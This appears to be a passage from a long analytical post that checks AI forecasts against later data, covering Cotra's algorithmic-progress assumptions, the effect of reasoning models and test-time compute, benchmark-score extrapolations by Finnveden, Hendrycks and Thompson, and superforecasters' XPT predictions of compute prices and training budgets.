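The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within each family share a training recipe but differ in size. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

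This estimate depends almost entirely on k. The LLaMA 2 family gives an estimate of 4 times a year and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Their figure still fits poorly with one of Cotra's reasons, that narrow, easily optimised tasks exaggerate progress. If they do, a broad measure should show slower progress than a narrow one, but the 38 benchmarks together give a faster rate than next-word prediction. Part of the difference may be that benchmark scores reflect improvements developers make after pretraining, which the 2024 estimate deliberately excludes.

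Catch-up progress, the rate at which later and often smaller models match what a frontier model could already do, is even faster. The same 2025 paper has a similar measure, which follows the models with the highest b at each date, whatever their size, instead of the most capable ones. By this measure, the rate rises to about 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of larger ones, because part of the compute behind them does not appear in their own training runs. Including them would probably raise the rate further. Cotra, however, asked how fast the compute needed for a capability nobody had yet built would fall. A catch-up rate is poor evidence about that, because later developers already know that the capability can be achieved.

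### Easy and hard targets

Astral Codex Ten explains Cotra's error by the choice of task: matching AlexNet was easy, with most of the improvements already found, while the frontier of AI is hard and has plenty left to find. The evidence for a link between difficulty and speed comes from an appendix by Erdil and Besiroglu, who calculated how fast the required compute fell for different levels of ImageNet accuracy:

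| Accuracy on the first guess | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

Their explanation differs from the essay's. When the target is low, researchers can reach it with an old design and a bit more compute, so the old design looks nearly as good as the new one. When the target is close to the best result so far, an old design might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach it, so nearly all the gain is attributed to the new algorithms. The measured gain from algorithms therefore depends on the choice of target as well as on how many good ideas are left.

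The tenfold spread also comes almost entirely from the last row. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time shortens by less than a third. Hernandez and Brown had the same concern and found a halving time of 17 months for reaching the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger classifier than AlexNet, and 16 months for reaching AlexNet's. So the difficulty of the target probably explains less of Cotra's error than the choice of field does. Her main source already reported that translation was improving more than twice as fast as image classification.

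### Whether the gains depend on scale

All of these estimates treat algorithmic progress as a function of time, but work from 2025 suggests that much of it depends on increases in compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers (the 2017 design behind today's language models) and small LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a lenient target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. The gap widened with size, and when they extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, they estimated that the LSTM would need 352 times as much.

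They found one other change that behaves this way. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had recommended spending most additional compute on more parameters, but DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study showed that parameters and data should grow equally, which gave a further 3.7-fold gain. The other innovations they included, such as better ways of normalising the numbers inside a network, together gave a gain of about 2.6 times. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year, and the two changes that behave this way account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly reports that the most important advances depended on compute, and that they had no effect on a small model or made it slightly worse.

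These results are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the fitted slope grows large over several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by varying the gap between the two slopes by 25% and found that the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

If slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress, the formula for effective compute is wrong to treat its three factors as independent. Cotra assumed that compute would grow more slowly after 2025, so her forecast would also have needed to assume slower algorithmic progress.

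The base year also matters more than it seems to. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large transformers of a recent, more efficient type. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, because they are twice as efficient as the ordinary transformer at every size.

Cotra's thresholds assume the algorithms of 2020, which were already transformers, so the 352-fold gain over the LSTM does not count against her. The other gains on the list multiply to at most 3.7 × 2.6, or about 10 times, by 2023, when her own rates allowed between 1.8 and 2.8 times. Her signed error after three years is therefore at most +0.5 to +0.7 OOM, a serious underestimate but a smaller one than the headline rates suggest. However, the list leaves out everything after 2023, as well as better training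 data, which Gundlach and colleagues think could provide a gain of up to 3 times.

### The size of the error

Cotra's halving times imply a gain of 0.43 to 0.75 OOM from 2020 to 2025. The table below shows the errors that result from applying each published rate to the same five years. The rates come mostly from earlier data, so the table assumes they held through 2025.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Gain over five years | Signed error on Cotra's forecast |
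|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7 times | none given | 1.1 OOMs | +0.4 to +0.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, text | 2.1 times | none given | 1.6 OOMs | +0.9 to +1.2 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 | 2.0 OOMs | +1.3 to +1.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, text | 2.8 times | 1.8 to 5.3 | 2.3 OOMs | +1.5 to +1.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 3.9 OOMs | +3.1 to +3.5 |

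The 2024 estimate seems the best single one to compare against, because it covers language models and its interval is fairly narrow. An error of about +1.5 to +1.8 orders of magnitude is a factor of 30 to 70.

Most of that error came from her source. If Cotra had used the 16-month figure unchanged, she would still have been about 1.1 OOMs short by 2025. Lengthening it added another 0.4 to 0.7 OOMs to the shortfall. Hernandez and Brown had argued in the same paper that their estimate of progress was probably too low, so her adjustment went in the opposite direction from the one they suggested.

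Her caps on improvement also look doubtful. At 2.8 times a year, a gain of 2 OOMs takes less than four and a half years. If the compute needed for a transformative model fell as fast as the compute needed for next-word prediction, then by 2025 the two lowest thresholds had already fallen by the most she allowed through 2100. Nobody can check that assumption until someone builds such a model.

### Reinforcement learning and long reasoning

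Developers train modern language models in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, and until recently this stage used by far the most training compute. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding tasks, have it write many attempts, and adjust its parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

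Models trained this way learn to write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They break a problem up, try an approach, check it and start again if it fails. They are now usually called reasoning models. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in preview in September 2024.

The extra writing takes compute every time somebody uses the model. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. In the method Erdil and Besiroglu use to count operations, the pass that produces a prediction accounts for a third of that, so generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. For a hypothetical model with 10¹¹ parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and 100,000 tokens of reasoning take about 2 × 10¹⁶, a hundred times as much. Training compute is the same in both cases.

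In Cotra's model, a forecaster can add the compute used for reinforcement learning to the training run, because both go into producing the model. The formula has no place for test-time compute. It treats the compute for a second of human thought as a fixed input to the training requirement, and doesn't allow for a weaker model making up the difference by running for longer.

Researchers knew about this trade-off before 2023. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex, using the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero, in which the program searches through possible continuations before each move. He varied both the training compute and the amount of search. A program trained with ten times more compute could reach the same strength with about 15 times less search, and more search could likewise make up for less training. The rules of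 Hex determine exactly which positions are legal and who has won, but most uses of language have no such rules. A forecaster who read the paper in 2021 could have seen that the trade-off was possible, but not that it would work for general-purpose models within three years.

GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5 but was probably trained with half as much compute or less, so ranking the two by training compute would put them in the wrong order. OpenAI has not published the figures, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and that GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, took more than 10²⁶. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, set to reason at length, scores 2.65. With their average value of k, the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 corresponds to about 28 times as much training compute. With the values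 from the separate LLaMA families, it corresponds to anywhere from 16 to over 100 times as much.

Capability also rose faster from 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the scores of frontier models and found the bend in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before the bend and 0.69 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. It found that the doubling time of that length fell from about seven months to about four in 2024, a speed-up of about 1.75 times.

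The statistical evidence for the bend is not strong. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. The estimated date, April 2024, is slightly early for reasoning models to be the cause, since o1 came five months later. But every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and METR's separate measure also suggests an acceleration. The acceleration is probably real, and reasoning models are probably the main cause, though other improvements in early 2024 may have contributed.

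### Ordinary progress or a different kind

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks reasoning models matter little to Cotra's forecast. He grants that there was a kink in 2024, but in a quantity she was not measuring, and he thinks it was probably too small to show on a scale of many orders of magnitude. Progress in AI has otherwise stayed smooth and measurable in effective compute, as her model assumed.

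Cotra's method relied on the relationship between training compute and capability. Her critics think that relationship has broken down in a way the method could not handle. Each generation of GPT used to take about 100 times the compute of the one before. GPT-5 used perhaps two or three times as much as GPT-4, and progress sped up anyway. Developers used to spend extra compute on training larger models, which cost proportionately more to run. Now they can instead use it to generate more text with the same model.

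A reasonable defence of Cotra is that the gains from test-time compute and reinforcement learning were large but came only once. Test-time compute quickly becomes expensive, and a long enough chain of reasoning costs more than hiring a person to do the work. Reinforcement learning started from almost nothing, so developers could multiply the compute used for it many times over while it was still a small part of the total cost. Once it costs as much as pretraining, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

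Alexander's point about size does not hold up well. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to as much as a tenfold increase, or one OOM, in pretraining compute. That is small next to the twelve OOMs that Cotra's model had to cover, but not next to her error on algorithms, which was about 1.5 to 1.8 OOMs by 2025 on a measure that excludes reasoning models. Adding one OOM would increase that error by more than half. At a rate of 3 times a year, one OOM is about two years of progress, and it arrived almost at once.

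He has a better case on classification, at least for reinforcement learning. A method that produces a more capable model from the same training compute is algorithmic progress by any definition, and a forecaster can express it as a multiplier. Test-time compute is harder to fit in, because the multiplier depends on how much compute the user allows for each answer. A threshold would then be a curve, with the training compute required falling as the compute per answer rises. Jones had drawn such a curve for Hex, so a forecaster in 2021 could have used the idea, but Cotra's model would have needed rebuilding to include it.

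If the gain came only once, capability growth should slow to its earlier pace when developers run out of cheap increases in reinforcement learning. It is too early to tell whether this will happen, because the faster pace that Ho and colleagues measured, 0.69 units a year, rests on models released up to late 2025, only about a year after o1.

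## Benchmark scores extrapolated from model size

Forecasts of spending, hardware prices and algorithms give only an amount of effective compute. The most direct way to forecast ability from that amount is to extend a curve of test scores to a model that nobody has trained yet.

Three projections from 2020 and 2021 reached very different conclusions. Lukas Finnveden thought that scaling up GPT-3 would eventually produce close to the best possible score on most language tests, at a price large companies could pay. Researchers at Berkeley calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% on competition mathematics. Researchers at MIT estimated that cutting the error rate in image recognition from 11.5% to 5% would cost about $100 billion.

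### From GPT-3's scores to a price

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden used the scores of the eight GPT-3 models on about 50 language tests. He sorted the tests into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and rescaled every score to run from chance to the best possible result. He often had to judge what the best possible result was. Where OpenAI reported a human score, he set the maximum about 5% above it, and for translation he found no good data and guessed. He gave each category equal weight in the average. A plain average over all tests bends upwards much more sharply for the largest models, because arithmetic had ten tests, more than any other category, and its scores rose steeply in those models.

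Finnveden plotted the scores against the models' prediction error, or loss, because it reflects both model size and training data. Size alone was a poor choice for the horizontal axis because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens. That was far more text than the small models needed, so they did unusually well for their size, and a curve of scores against size would understate the gain from making a model bigger. Using loss assumes that two models with the same loss will do equally well on the tests, whatever their size and training data.

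He then fitted both straight lines and S-curves to the points. He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above about 90%, because progress usually slows near the top. The S-curves run from 0 to 100% and are steepest at 50%. He treated them as his median guess, though he thought they were more likely to be too low than too high. The data could not show which shape was right, because an S-curve looks like a straight line until it starts to bend. Three categories fitted neither shape well. Scores on arithmetic and on unscrambling words hardly moved in the small models and then rose quickly. On ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool earlier language models, even the full GPT-3 scored barely above chance. He fitted no straight lines to these three and no S-curve to ANLI.

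Finally, Finnveden converted loss into FLOP using the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published earlier in 2020. Two of their formulas conflict at large sizes. One gives the lowest loss a developer can reach with a given amount of compute, and the other gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens until it stops improving. Beyond about a trillion parameters, the first formula implies less compute than a single pass through the data in the second would take, which is impossible. Finnveden used the second formula and assumed one pass, using the standard estimate of 6 × N × D FLOP. Under that formula, D should grow as N^0.74, so compute grows as N^1.74, and 10,000 times as much compute is enough to train a model about 200 times as large.

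At 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $1 billion would buy 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 800 times the compute used to train GPT-3. Finnveden concluded that near-best scores were at least three orders of magnitude away and that he would be somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase were enough. He thought five to six orders of magnitude would more likely than not be enough, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Allowing for better software and possible shortages of training text, he cut that to $10–100 billion, and he expected cheaper hardware to lower it to $1–10 billion within five to ten years.

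He allowed for faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. He would not have been surprised by a gain of one or two orders of magnitude in five years, which is closer to the 2.3 implied by Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate.

### Checks against PaLM, PaLM 2 and GPT-4

Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens. Finnveden added its scores to his old chart in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022) without changing the curves. Google had not reported a loss he could use, so he inferred one from the model's size and data. His comparison therefore tests the scaling law and the score curves together, and errors in the two could cancel.

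In May 2023 he did the same for PaLM 2 and GPT-4. By then the Chinchilla study had shown that Kaplan's recipe used too little data, so he redrew the chart with the Chinchilla formula:

R = 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

R is the reducible loss, the part that a larger model or more text can remove. For PaLM, the parameter term is 0.04 and the data term is 0.19, so the model was limited much more by its amount of training text than by its size. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens would reach about 0.25, compared with PaLM's 0.23, using less than a quarter of the compute. Switching to the new formula therefore moves the forecast date for any given score earlier. The same correction raises a threshold based on brain size, because a model with a fixed number of parameters now needs more data. Finnveden calculated that the correction added about 2.5 OOMs to the median of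 that part of Cotra's model.

Neither new model was a clean test of the predictions. Google had not published PaLM 2's size, so he relied on a press leak, which left the model's compute uncertain by a factor of more than three. Google also reported PaLM 2's scores when the model was given one worked example per test, so he compared them with the older models' one-example scores. OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 tests he had been tracking.

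| Model | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Ahead of the curve | On the curve | Behind the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 times | SuperGLUE | Common sense, reading comprehension | Sentence completion, Winograd, factual questions |
| PaLM 2 | 13 to 47 times | As for PaLM | As for PaLM | As for PaLM |
| GPT-4 | About 70 times | ARC | HellaSwag | WinoGrande, DROP |

SuperGLUE is a standard set of eight language-understanding tests. Winograd and WinoGrande test whether a model can tell who or what a pronoun refers to, ARC consists of school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can tell how an everyday scene continues, and DROP combines reading with arithmetic. PaLM also made large gains on ANLI, which did not surprise Finnveden because scores on that test were at the bottom of an S-curve.

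The average was on trend for PaLM and GPT-4, and it was on trend for PaLM 2 within the uncertainty about compute. Finnveden plotted these results and gave a short verdict on each category, but did not give errors in percentage points.

He did not consider the match a clear success. Two years of algorithmic progress separated GPT-3 from PaLM, so PaLM should have beaten a curve fitted to GPT-3. He thought that an average merely on the curve was probably slightly below trend once that progress was taken into account. At the 2.8-fold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, two years of progress are equal to about 0.9 OOM of compute, as much as the whole increase in physical compute from GPT-3 to PaLM. The actual gain was smaller because PaLM did not use the Chinchilla improvement. Still, the curves may have overstated the effect of scale alone, with better algorithms making up the difference.

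The checks also don't test his main prediction, which concerned models three to six OOMs beyond GPT-3, because GPT-4 was only 1.8 OOMs beyond it. The largest run of 2025 was about three OOMs above GPT-3, enough to test the near end of that range. But these tests reveal less about a model as scores approach the maximum. Finnveden wrote in 2022 that newer and harder tests would be more informative, and OpenAI reported only four of the old ones, which suggests that nobody will complete the comparison.

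### Epoch AI's back-test

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) estimates the method's error more precisely. The researchers collected scores on two large collections of tests, BIG-Bench and MMLU, for 11 kinds of language model in 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. For each model, they calculated a loss from its size and training data, then estimated how much compute a run with the ideal balance of size and data would need to reach that loss. They used this figure, which they call scaled compute, to compare models trained with different proportions of size and data on one axis.

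They then hid the models with the most scaled compute, fitted an S-curve to the rest, and compared the curve with the hidden scores. One order of magnitude of scaled compute beyond the fitted data, the average error on the combined benchmarks was 6 percentage points, and it grew with distance. A 6-point error is acceptable for forecasting whether the next model will score 50% or 80%.

Single tasks were harder to forecast. The error was under 10% for more than half of them, and the curves did better than guessing or predicting each task's average. But forecasts for a minority of tasks missed by a lot, especially on tasks scored by multiple choice. Combining tasks helps because a sudden jump on one is diluted by the others. Epoch AI also found that the method does not work well when all the available models score close to zero, because those scores give little information about where the steep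 part of the curve begins.

A back-test makes a method look somewhat more accurate than it is. Here the researchers already knew the held-out scores and could choose S-curves after seeing which shape worked. They published one forecast about future models, but not until June 2023, which is too late to count here. They predicted that models would pass 80% on BIG-Bench, about the human level, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, with a 90% chance of reaching that score by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

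### Abilities that appear abruptly

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) argued that some abilities, such as arithmetic in GPT-3, are absent from small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. If so, nobody could forecast those abilities by extending a curve from the small models, because the curve would be flat.

Others replied that the jump often comes from how the test is marked. Suppose that an answer has five digits and that a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵:

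| Accuracy on each digit | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

If accuracy on each digit of a numerical answer rises steadily as models grow, accuracy on the whole answer stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A test that gives credit for each digit would show no jump. On this view, the ability develops gradually, and all-or-nothing marking hides the early progress.

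The reply seems right about many of the jumps, but it solves only part of the forecaster's problem. Somebody who wants a calculation done needs the whole answer to be correct, so the measure that jumps is often the one that matters. A forecaster can extrapolate the accuracy of the parts and use it to calculate the accuracy of the whole, but only if developers publish scores for the parts and the forecaster knows how many parts have to be right.

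Epoch AI attributed some earlier findings of unpredictability to small samples, since a jump that looks abrupt with only a few models can look much smoother with more. Scores on some of its tasks still clearly did not fit any S-curve. Finnveden thought GPT-3 jumped on arithmetic and unscrambling because they are narrow tasks, which a model does reliably once it has learned the trick. He thought a sudden jump was much less likely across a broad range of skills.

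### Competition mathematics

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, March 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from American school competitions. A model must give the exact final answer, so guesses are rarely right. For a rough human comparison, six university students attempted 20 of the problems. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

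The models they tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. They took four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, pretrained them further on a large set of mathematics exercises, and then trained them on MATH problems:

| Parameters | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 5.4% |
| 0.3 billion | 6.2% |
| 0.7 billion | 6.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% |

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" estimated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% on MATH, assuming that the score rises by a fixed amount each time the model grows tenfold. The GPT-2 scores alone give the same estimate. A 15-fold increase in size, or 1.18 orders of magnitude (OOMs), raised the score by 1.5 points to 6.9%, which is about 1.28 points per OOM. At that rate, the remaining 33.1 points would take about 26 more OOMs, and 1.5 × 10⁹ × 10²⁶ is about 10³⁵.

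The estimate was very sensitive to sampling error and to the choice of curve. The test set has 5,000 problems, so sampling error alone leaves the 1.5-point gain uncertain by almost a point either way, and the increase in model size needed to reach 40% could then be anything from 16 to 70 orders of magnitude. An S-curve through the same two scores, those of the smallest and largest models, reaches 40% at about 10¹⁹ parameters, which is still impractical but 16 orders of magnitude below the estimate.

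Hendrycks and colleagues thought larger models would soon solve LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, and said that scale was solving most other text-based tasks. But they said that if the trend on MATH continued, larger models would not be enough and progress would need new algorithms.

### How Minerva passed 40%

Fifteen months later, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported that Google's Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH. To make Minerva, the researchers further trained three sizes of PaLM on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages with mathematical notation. They kept the formulas, which ordinary text processing often strips out.

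Minerva writes out its working before it gives an answer. The researchers also had it solve each problem many times, 64 times for the largest model and 256 for the smaller ones, and took the most common final answer. This helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but usually very few to get it right, so correct attempts are more likely to agree on an answer.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
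|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, the extra mathematical text added 25 points and voting added another 17. The main results on MATH include no run without written working, so they don't isolate its effect. The 62-billion-parameter version passed 40% with about 24 orders of magnitude fewer parameters than the 2021 projection required.

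The projection was much more accurate about the effect of size alone. The line through the GPT-2 scores, extended to 540 billion parameters, gives 10.2%, and PaLM scored 8.8% at that size. The agreement is partly luck, because Hendrycks and colleagues had given their GPT-2 models extra training on mathematics that PaLM did not get, and the same line gives about 8% for the smallest PaLM, which scored 1.5%. Still, scaling up left PaLM far from 40%, as Hendrycks and colleagues had said it would. Its score rose by about 4.7 points per tenfold increase in parameters between its two largest sizes, and at that rate it would have needed more than 10¹⁸ parameters to reach 40%.

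"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" wrongly treated the alternative to scale as hard to find. Its phrase "new algorithmic advancements" suggests a breakthrough, but Google's gains came mostly from more of the right text and more attempts at each problem. The paper's own results already pointed to the value of the right text, since pretraining on mathematics exercises had raised a GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters to the level of a GPT-3 with 13 billion, a model 130 times larger.

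The benefit of written working would have been harder to predict from the experiments in "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset". When the largest GPT-2 wrote a full solution before answering, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because an early mistake derailed the rest. The paper did predict that written working would help once models made fewer such mistakes. Minerva's size therefore mattered in a way that the GPT-2 trend could not capture, since a larger model can benefit from a technique that hurts a small one. Voting also moved some of the computation from training to use, an early example of a shift that reasoning models later made routine. With solutions of up to 512 tokens, 64 attempts take as many as 33,000 tokens per problem.

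### Image recognition

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) used data from 1,058 papers to examine how much compute each improvement had taken, focusing mainly on ImageNet.

"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" starts from a theoretical minimum for the compute needed to reduce error. Modern networks work best with more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow with the number of examples, n. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so it grows at least as n². In statistical theory, error falls at best as 1/√n, so reaching an error of e takes a number of examples at least proportional to 1/e² and compute at least proportional to 1/e⁴. Halving the error would therefore take at least 16 times the compute.

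The published models did much worse than this. Measured by the operations in one pass through the network, compute grew as about the ninth power of 1/e, with a 95% interval from 7 to 13.9. Measured by the capacity of the hardware that developers used for training, the exponent was about 14. In their projections the researchers started from a 2020 error of 11.5%, at about 10²³ FLOP and $1 million, and the rounded results match the second exponent:

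compute = 10²³ × (11.5 ÷ e)¹⁴

For an error of 5%, this formula gives 10⁵ times as much compute as in 2020, or about 10²⁸ FLOP, at an estimated cost of $100 billion. For 1%, the estimated cost was $10²⁰, roughly a million times the world's annual output. A formula in which compute rises exponentially fitted the data about as well but gave a cost of $10¹⁹ for the 5% target, 100 million times the first estimate.

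Thompson and colleagues meant these costs to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and did not expect anyone to pay them. They concluded that deep learning could not reach the targets "along current trends."

*CoCa* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had lowered the record error to 9.0% by May 2022, using a model trained on labelled photographs and captioned images from the web. According to the formula, reaching 9.0% would take about 31 times the 2020 level of compute, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than was used to train PaLM. CoCa had 2.1 billion parameters against PaLM's 540 billion, so its training probably used far less compute, which would make the projection too pessimistic even for this small drop in error. The record was still 4 percentage points above the 5% target.

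Some of that gap comes from errors in ImageNet's labels rather than from compute. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation images, which researchers use for scoring, and found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. A third of the images show objects from more than one category, and 3.8% show none of the categories. A system that recognised every object perfectly would therefore score about 88% on the original labels. CoCa scored higher, at 91%, presumably because Yu and colleagues trained it on labels of the same kind and it picked up some of the annotators' habits. Reaching 95% on the original labels would mean reproducing many of their mistakes. The best models have passed 95% on newer label sets that accept any correct object, but this is an easier standard than the one Thompson and colleagues projected.

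The researchers also warned more broadly that compute would soon hold deep learning back because further progress was becoming unsustainably expensive. They misjudged how much compute developers would buy and how well developers would use it. They had estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute, but they left this out of their cost projections, partly because they suspected that it did not apply at the frontier. The largest run of 2025 used about 3.6 OOMs more compute than their 2020 starting point. Five years of algorithmic progress at their estimated rate add 1.7 OOMs, for a total of 5.3, slightly more than the five they thought the 5% target required. Nobody has used a run of that size to classify photographs, but a run that big cost somewhere between $450 million and $900 million. The $100 billion projection was based on the hardware and methods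 of 2020 and soon went out of date.

### Why Finnveden's curves held up better

Finnveden, Hendrycks and Thompson used much the same method, and all three warned that trends might not continue. Finnveden's projection has been more accurate, mainly because of the data he had and how far he had to extrapolate from it.

| | Finnveden, language | Hendrycks and colleagues, mathematics | Thompson and colleagues, images |
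|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the curve | Eight sizes of one model | Four sizes of one model, 1.2 OOMs apart | Published models from many groups |
| Distance extended | 0.9 to 1.8 OOMs of compute in the checks so far | 26 OOMs of parameters | 5 OOMs of compute for the 5% target |
| Starting scores | Mostly well clear of chance | 5% to 7%, close to zero | 88.5%, close to the limit set by wrong labels |
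| What later developers changed | Size and data, in a similar recipe | Training text and number of attempts | Training data and model design |

The forecasts differ most plainly in how far they extrapolated. The MATH projection extended about 22 times as far as the range of model sizes it was based on. If Finnveden had predicted the performance of a model 26 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3, his answer would have been just as meaningless, and his actual forecast, for three to six orders of magnitude, has not been tested. Epoch AI's 6-point error is for an extrapolation of one order of magnitude.

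Starting scores matter because of the shape of an S-curve. Near the bottom, a little noise in the scores greatly changes where the steep part seems to begin. Near the top, flaws in the test start to count as errors by the model. Most of GPT-3's categories were between these extremes, and Finnveden rightly did not extend straight lines for the others. Every model that Hendrycks and colleagues could test scored near zero. Their data supported the conclusion, which turned out to be true, that the score would stay low for at least another order of magnitude or so of plain scaling, but contained almost no information about when it would reach 40%.

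The third difference is how much effort developers put into raising scores by means other than scale. PaLM was trained in nearly the same way as GPT-3, with more parameters and more text, so a curve fitted to GPT-3 described its scores well. When Google's researchers wanted a better score in mathematics, they changed the training method. A low score on a well-known test gives developers a reason to look for something other than scale, and a worse projection gives them a stronger one. Developers of large language models put less of this effort into the benchmarks in Finnveden's set, which they mostly reported as a general check on a new model.

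A curve fitted to models with a fixed recipe gives a reasonable forecast of what the same recipe will do at a somewhat larger size. It therefore gives a rough lower limit on what developers will achieve with that much compute, but no upper limit, because developers can change the recipe. Finnveden read his curves in roughly this way when he lowered his cost estimates to account for better software. Hendrycks et al. and Thompson et al. both described how a better recipe might break the trend, but the figures people remember from their papers, 10³⁵ parameters and $100 billion, don't account for this.

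## Forecasters who predicted both compute and benchmark scores

Finnveden, Hendrycks and Thompson each used a formula to convert size or compute into a score, so a reader can work out which part of the forecast failed. In forecasting contests, the same people predict how much developers will spend on compute and how well models will do on tests, but they can predict small budgets and high scores without explaining how the two fit together. Contest results therefore show the direction of each error, but not exactly how much of the error came from predicting compute and how much from converting compute to scores. Even the directions are only loosely comparable, because not everyone answered every question.

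### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the XPT from June to October 2022 to find out whether superforecasters and experts who disagreed about catastrophic risks could persuade each other. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, let them argue again and collected new individual forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on it. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that improved the accuracy of other people's forecasts.

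Three of the questions roughly match inputs in Cotra's model: spending on the largest AI experiment, the lowest price of computing speed, and the efficiency of training on ImageNet. For each date, participants gave five percentiles of their forecast, from the 5th to the 95th. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these questions.

The superforecasters' median forecast for the price of compute at the end of 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, after Hadshar's conversion. The H100 delivers between 4.4 × 10¹⁷ and 8.9 × 10¹⁷, depending on how long the chip lasts, so the error is between −0.2 and +0.1 orders of magnitude. Those figures allow for unused chip speed and other costs. Without these allowances, a chip that lasts four years delivers 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which is four times the forecast and well above the top of the superforecasters' 90% range, 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Some participants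 had used old data and unknowingly forecast future prices that were higher than prices at the time.

Their spending forecast was worse. Their median for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, with a range of $10 million to $70 million. GPT-4 cost about $100 million at Cotra's implied price for 2022. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025 and presumably trained largely in 2024, took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost at least $110 million to $230 million at the H100 prices above. A similar question in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* resolved at $178 million. These figures put the error at roughly +0.5 to +0.8 OOM after little more than two years.

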